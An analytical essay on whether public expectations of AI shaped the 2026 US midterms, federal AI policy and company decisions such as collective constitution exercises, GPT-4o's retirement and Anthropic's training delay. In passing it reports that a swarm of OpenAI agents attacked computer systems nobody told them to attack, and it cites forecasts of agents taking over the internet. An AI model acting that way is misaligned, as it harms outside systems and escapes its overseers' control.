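Many political strategists think AI ranks too low among voters' concerns to change elections. If they are right, politicians can ignore what people expect from AI. Before the midterms, Pew found that the economy was voters' top issue (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and Gallup found that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

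Surveys from around election day seem to conflict on how much data centres and AI mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named data centres as the country's most important issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. Buchanan's company found that only 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote, which ranked it last among the issues listed. Yet in the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor.

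| Survey | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News poll, October | The most important issue | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Buchanan's poll, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| Exit polls, 3 November | How much data centres mattered to their vote | More than half said they were a major factor |

These results are compatible because a person can have only one most important issue but many major factors. Suppose the bookkeeper's electricity bill has gone up and she blames a new data centre. She might name the cost of living as her most important issue and still tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor. Her concern about data centres is missed if she is asked only for her most important issue, but asking about major factors may exaggerate it, since people can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote.

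If 1% of voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the margin would change by 2 percentage points, which could decide a very close race. But many of the people who named AI would presumably have voted the same way without it. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

#### Did supporters of AI lose because of it?

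Newsweek tried to show an effect by rating every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost when it published its analysis, 13 (87%) were boosters. Newsweek gives the share among defeated Republican senators as 60%, but two boosters out of five is 40%.

The 87% means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, supporting AI made no difference. Republicans did badly in general, and Newsweek's ratings show that they were much more favourable to data centres than Democrats were, averaging 3.64 compared with 1.97. An unpopular president would therefore produce a list of defeated boosters even if no voter cared about AI. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

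The advertising evidence suggests the opposite but has a similar weakness. Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertisements that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, reports that Democrats who emphasised them in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. That may be because candidates in difficult races were more likely to try the issue. Reason suggests that Democrats could not gain much by opposing data centres because candidates in both parties had turned against them.

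That explanation suggests that public opinion can have an influence that doesn't show up in election results. If both candidates in a race promise to restrict data centres because voters want it, the issue cannot decide who wins, but the winner will have made the promise. Low rankings and small effects on votes are therefore weak evidence that politicians ignored public opinion. The 2026 results suggest that opinion about data centres changed what many candidates promised, but offer little support for the claim that AI decided who controlled Congress.

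### Federal policy against public opinion

National policy has followed public opinion much less closely. Trump continued to defend data centres in August 2026, when politicians in both parties were abandoning them, and said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one for its jobs and taxes. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax". ABC News reports that after meeting technology executives in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In a Quinnipiac poll earlier in the year, about three-quarters of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Labow found that only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

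Political scientists have long argued that when an issue is complex and few people follow it, experts and interest groups make the decisions. This describes federal AI policy better than local disputes over data centres. Residents can see the site of a proposed data centre and vote on that question alone. In a congressional election, they choose between candidates with positions on dozens of subjects, and the safety testing of AI models is unlikely to be their top concern.

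Money may help explain the difference, but political spending had mixed results in 2026. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in support in August 2025 and helped candidates in both parties. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups of this kind struggled to turn their spending into victories.

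Party competition also gives voters little influence over federal AI policy. In the poll that Labow reports, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When voters don't think the other party would do better, a party can disappoint them on AI without losing many of their votes.

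## Whether public expectations have changed what AI companies do

A company can respond to public opinion much faster than Congress can, because its managers don't need a vote to change a product. But a company may do what the public wants for other reasons, such as a new law or the prospect of more sales. Evidence that public opinion influenced a company therefore has to meet the same standard as evidence that it influenced policy.

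AI companies can change how their models behave, when they release or withdraw models, what they tell the public and politicians, and how fast they develop new models. The evidence of public influence is best for model behaviour, because two companies have asked people outside the industry to help write the rules for it.

### Asking the public for rules

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible responses and judges which one fits a principle better. Anthropic's own employees wrote the constitution Claude had in 2023. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) points to a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how their models behave.

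| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 American adults who had recently read and talked about AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| Task | Vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain the ranking |
| Match with the company's own rules | About 50% overlap in concepts and values | About 80% agreement |
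| Immediate result | An experimental model | Some changes to the Model Spec |

In the first exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, people used Polis, an online platform for group discussion, according to Anthropic's blog post. They started with 21 sample rules, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, then removed hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically impossible statements, which left 275.

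Polis, which groups participants by how they vote, found two groups. A statement entered the public's constitution only if enough people in both groups agreed with it. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one support a rule, 69% of all participants support it, but it would probably fail. This method prevents a majority from imposing its rules, but it also leaves out the subjects that divide people most. The two groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, so the constitution includes neither view.

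The public's constitution put more emphasis than Anthropic's own on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. Anthropic says it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts.

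These were research models, but the exercise also affected a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The change is small, but its link to public input is unusually clear because Anthropic named the source.

In OpenAI's exercise, people judged example answers rather than writing rules. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an AI model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec, and that its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If this means agreement about which of two answers is better, random rankings would score 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The model had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of its agreement with the public may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

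The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and an AI model each proposed changes to the Model Spec to reduce these disagreements, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not adopt participants' preferences on politically tailored content or erotica.

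OpenAI had reasons to reject some of the changes participants requested. Participants judged single conversations, while the reviewers had to consider whether a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a huge scale. But the company also chose the prompts and never asked participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists both as limitations.

The work grew out of pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, that OpenAI mentioned in February 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in collective alignment, which is a statement of intent and not evidence of further changes.

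Both exercises asked what AI should do, so they measured preferences rather than expectations. Someone might vote for a rule that chatbots must give balanced information while expecting them to flatter their users. Public input explains a few of the rules that models now follow, but public expectations about AI did not directly shape those rules.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Many users protested, including on Reddit. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The complaints almost certainly caused the reversal, since it came so quickly and gave protesters nearly what they had asked for.

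The complaints probably worked because OpenAI wanted to keep its paying subscribers, who could cancel. It restored GPT-4o for them but not for free users. In February 2026, it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

If a chatbot has 100 million daily users, 0.1% of them is 100,000 people, who could easily fill a forum with complaints. The percentage who used GPT-4o probably understates how many people liked it, because free users could not choose it and subscribers had to select it themselves. Neither the number of complaints nor the number of daily users measures how many people wanted the model back.

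The protest is even weaker evidence of public expectations. Like complaints on Reddit, it came from dissatisfied users, who were objecting to the loss of a product they already had. People could have signed the petition whether they expected AI to destroy millions of jobs or to change very little.

### Public distrust as a business risk

American companies that want to sell shares to the public must first tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (28%), according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In SpaceX's filing, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%).

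Two months earlier, Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn had relayed a CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was expected to list the public backlash against AI as a key risk. According to the report, the backlash could cost the company money because its revenue depends on how much computing power it can get, and most Americans oppose new data centres near their homes. In early meetings, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief what would happen if construction slowed.

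That was a prediction about the filing. In the published version, Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This political risk is different from public distrust, because some officials dislike Anthropic because they think it wants too many restrictions, whereas most Americans want more regulation.

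Another warning concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects that its reputation may suffer however the court case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These expectations concern customers, who are a small and unusual part of the public.

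Filings are a poor guide to what worries a company most. Listing a risk gives some legal protection if it later comes true, so lawyers have reason to include everything they can think of. Readers also disagree about the tone of Anthropic's filing. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger from AI and tries to sound like a normal company.

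#### Lobbying and opinion research

A company that knows what the public wants may try to prevent it. Leading the Future, a political network backed by an OpenAI co-founder, announced its funding in 2025, when polls already showed that most Americans wanted more regulation. Its spending suggests that its donors thought elected officials could affect their business, but it isn't evidence that they were moving closer to public opinion.

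Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken positions closer to those of most voters. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposed the attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. He now argues that a federal law should set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further because the situation is urgent. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. His agreement with the polls could be a coincidence, or he may hold these views for the same reasons voters do.

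AI companies also study public opinion themselves. Anthropic has used Claude to interview about 81,000 Claude users. This sample leaves out people who avoid Claude, who may have the strongest objections to AI. Google sponsored the Ipsos survey that contrasted regulation with scientific progress, and could use the results in arguments with governments. To show that such research changed a decision, a company would have to publish both what it had planned beforehand and what it did afterwards.

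### Why Anthropic slowed down

In January 2026, Amodei thought slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. By 12 September he had changed his mind, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face's.

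Amodei writes in the essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. He presents the extra time as a benefit of slowing down, not as the reason he came to support it.

Pressure from Anthropic's own staff is another possible explanation. Employees had warned that week that AI could lead to human extinction, and one had resigned over safety a few days before, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. The timing fits, but Amodei may have started writing before any of this happened.

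Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to all, so the proposal suited Anthropic's interests whether or not Amodei was sincere. This argument is weaker for anything Anthropic does alone, since its competitors could then catch up.

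In November, Anthropic acted alone. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares that Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic could protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

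He does not mention public opinion in that explanation. Voters had turned against data centres less than four weeks earlier, but the timing alone is no evidence that the election influenced him. The same argument would apply equally to Anthropic's stock market debut, which took place less than two weeks before the essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

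A stated reason can also be incomplete. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. To rule that out, outsiders would need records of how the company had planned to use its computers. Independent evaluators might be able to check, because Anthropic has begun to give them access similar to that of its employees.

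The delay may also matter less than its length suggests. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the delay but wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement. Amodei, by contrast, considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

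#### What Amodei thinks influences companies

In the November essay, Amodei also explains why he thinks AI companies adopt safer practices. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

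Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that people who want to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they would fit in. Other companies could then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. Survey researchers have the same problem with respondents who give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

If Amodei is right, a few hundred sought-after engineers may have more influence on safety practices than millions of worried citizens. Public expectations could still affect those practices indirectly by influencing the engineers, who read the same news as everyone else and have friends and relatives who ask about their work. Interviews with recruits who chose between two companies could show how often public expectations affected their choice.

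### Companies as a source of expectations

When an AI company and the public expect the same thing, either may have influenced the other. Executives' forecasts spread quickly. In September, Amodei wrote an essay saying he worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Puel's journal, *Le Grand Continent*, published a French translation the same day. Six weeks later, Ortutay repeated the forecast in a news story about Anthropic's shares, where it reached people who might never read an essay on AI safety.

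Forecasts can also change as people repeat them. Nolan gives Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity as 10–25%, while a commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave it as 15–25%. The difference is small, but the second range makes Amodei seem more pessimistic.

It is harder to show that people believe what they hear. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and has often written about this hope. In the LEAP survey, members of the public made far more modest forecasts for AI-assisted drugs, and the wider public may be even more doubtful.

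People may find executives' warnings easier to believe than their promises, because a company seems to gain nothing by calling its own product dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines did not test whether the source of a warning matters. Researchers could test this by showing people the same forecast, attributed to a chief executive, a university scientist or no one, and asking them for their own estimate before they see it and a month later.

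#### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, executives argued in public about a future that few polls had covered. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and make the separate judgment that in many cases it should.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that carries out a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

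All three executives were taking a popular position, judging by the September poll that Labow reports. They could have known about the poll, since it came first. But Wang and Altman also had a commercial reason to distance themselves from a competitor, and Amodei had to answer a damaging story about his company.

The dispute may have affected public expectations more than they affected it. Someone who had thought of AI only as a threat to her job could now read that people who build it expect it to make society's decisions. If a survey next year finds that more Americans expect this too, their agreement with Anthropic's employees will not show that the company listened to the public.
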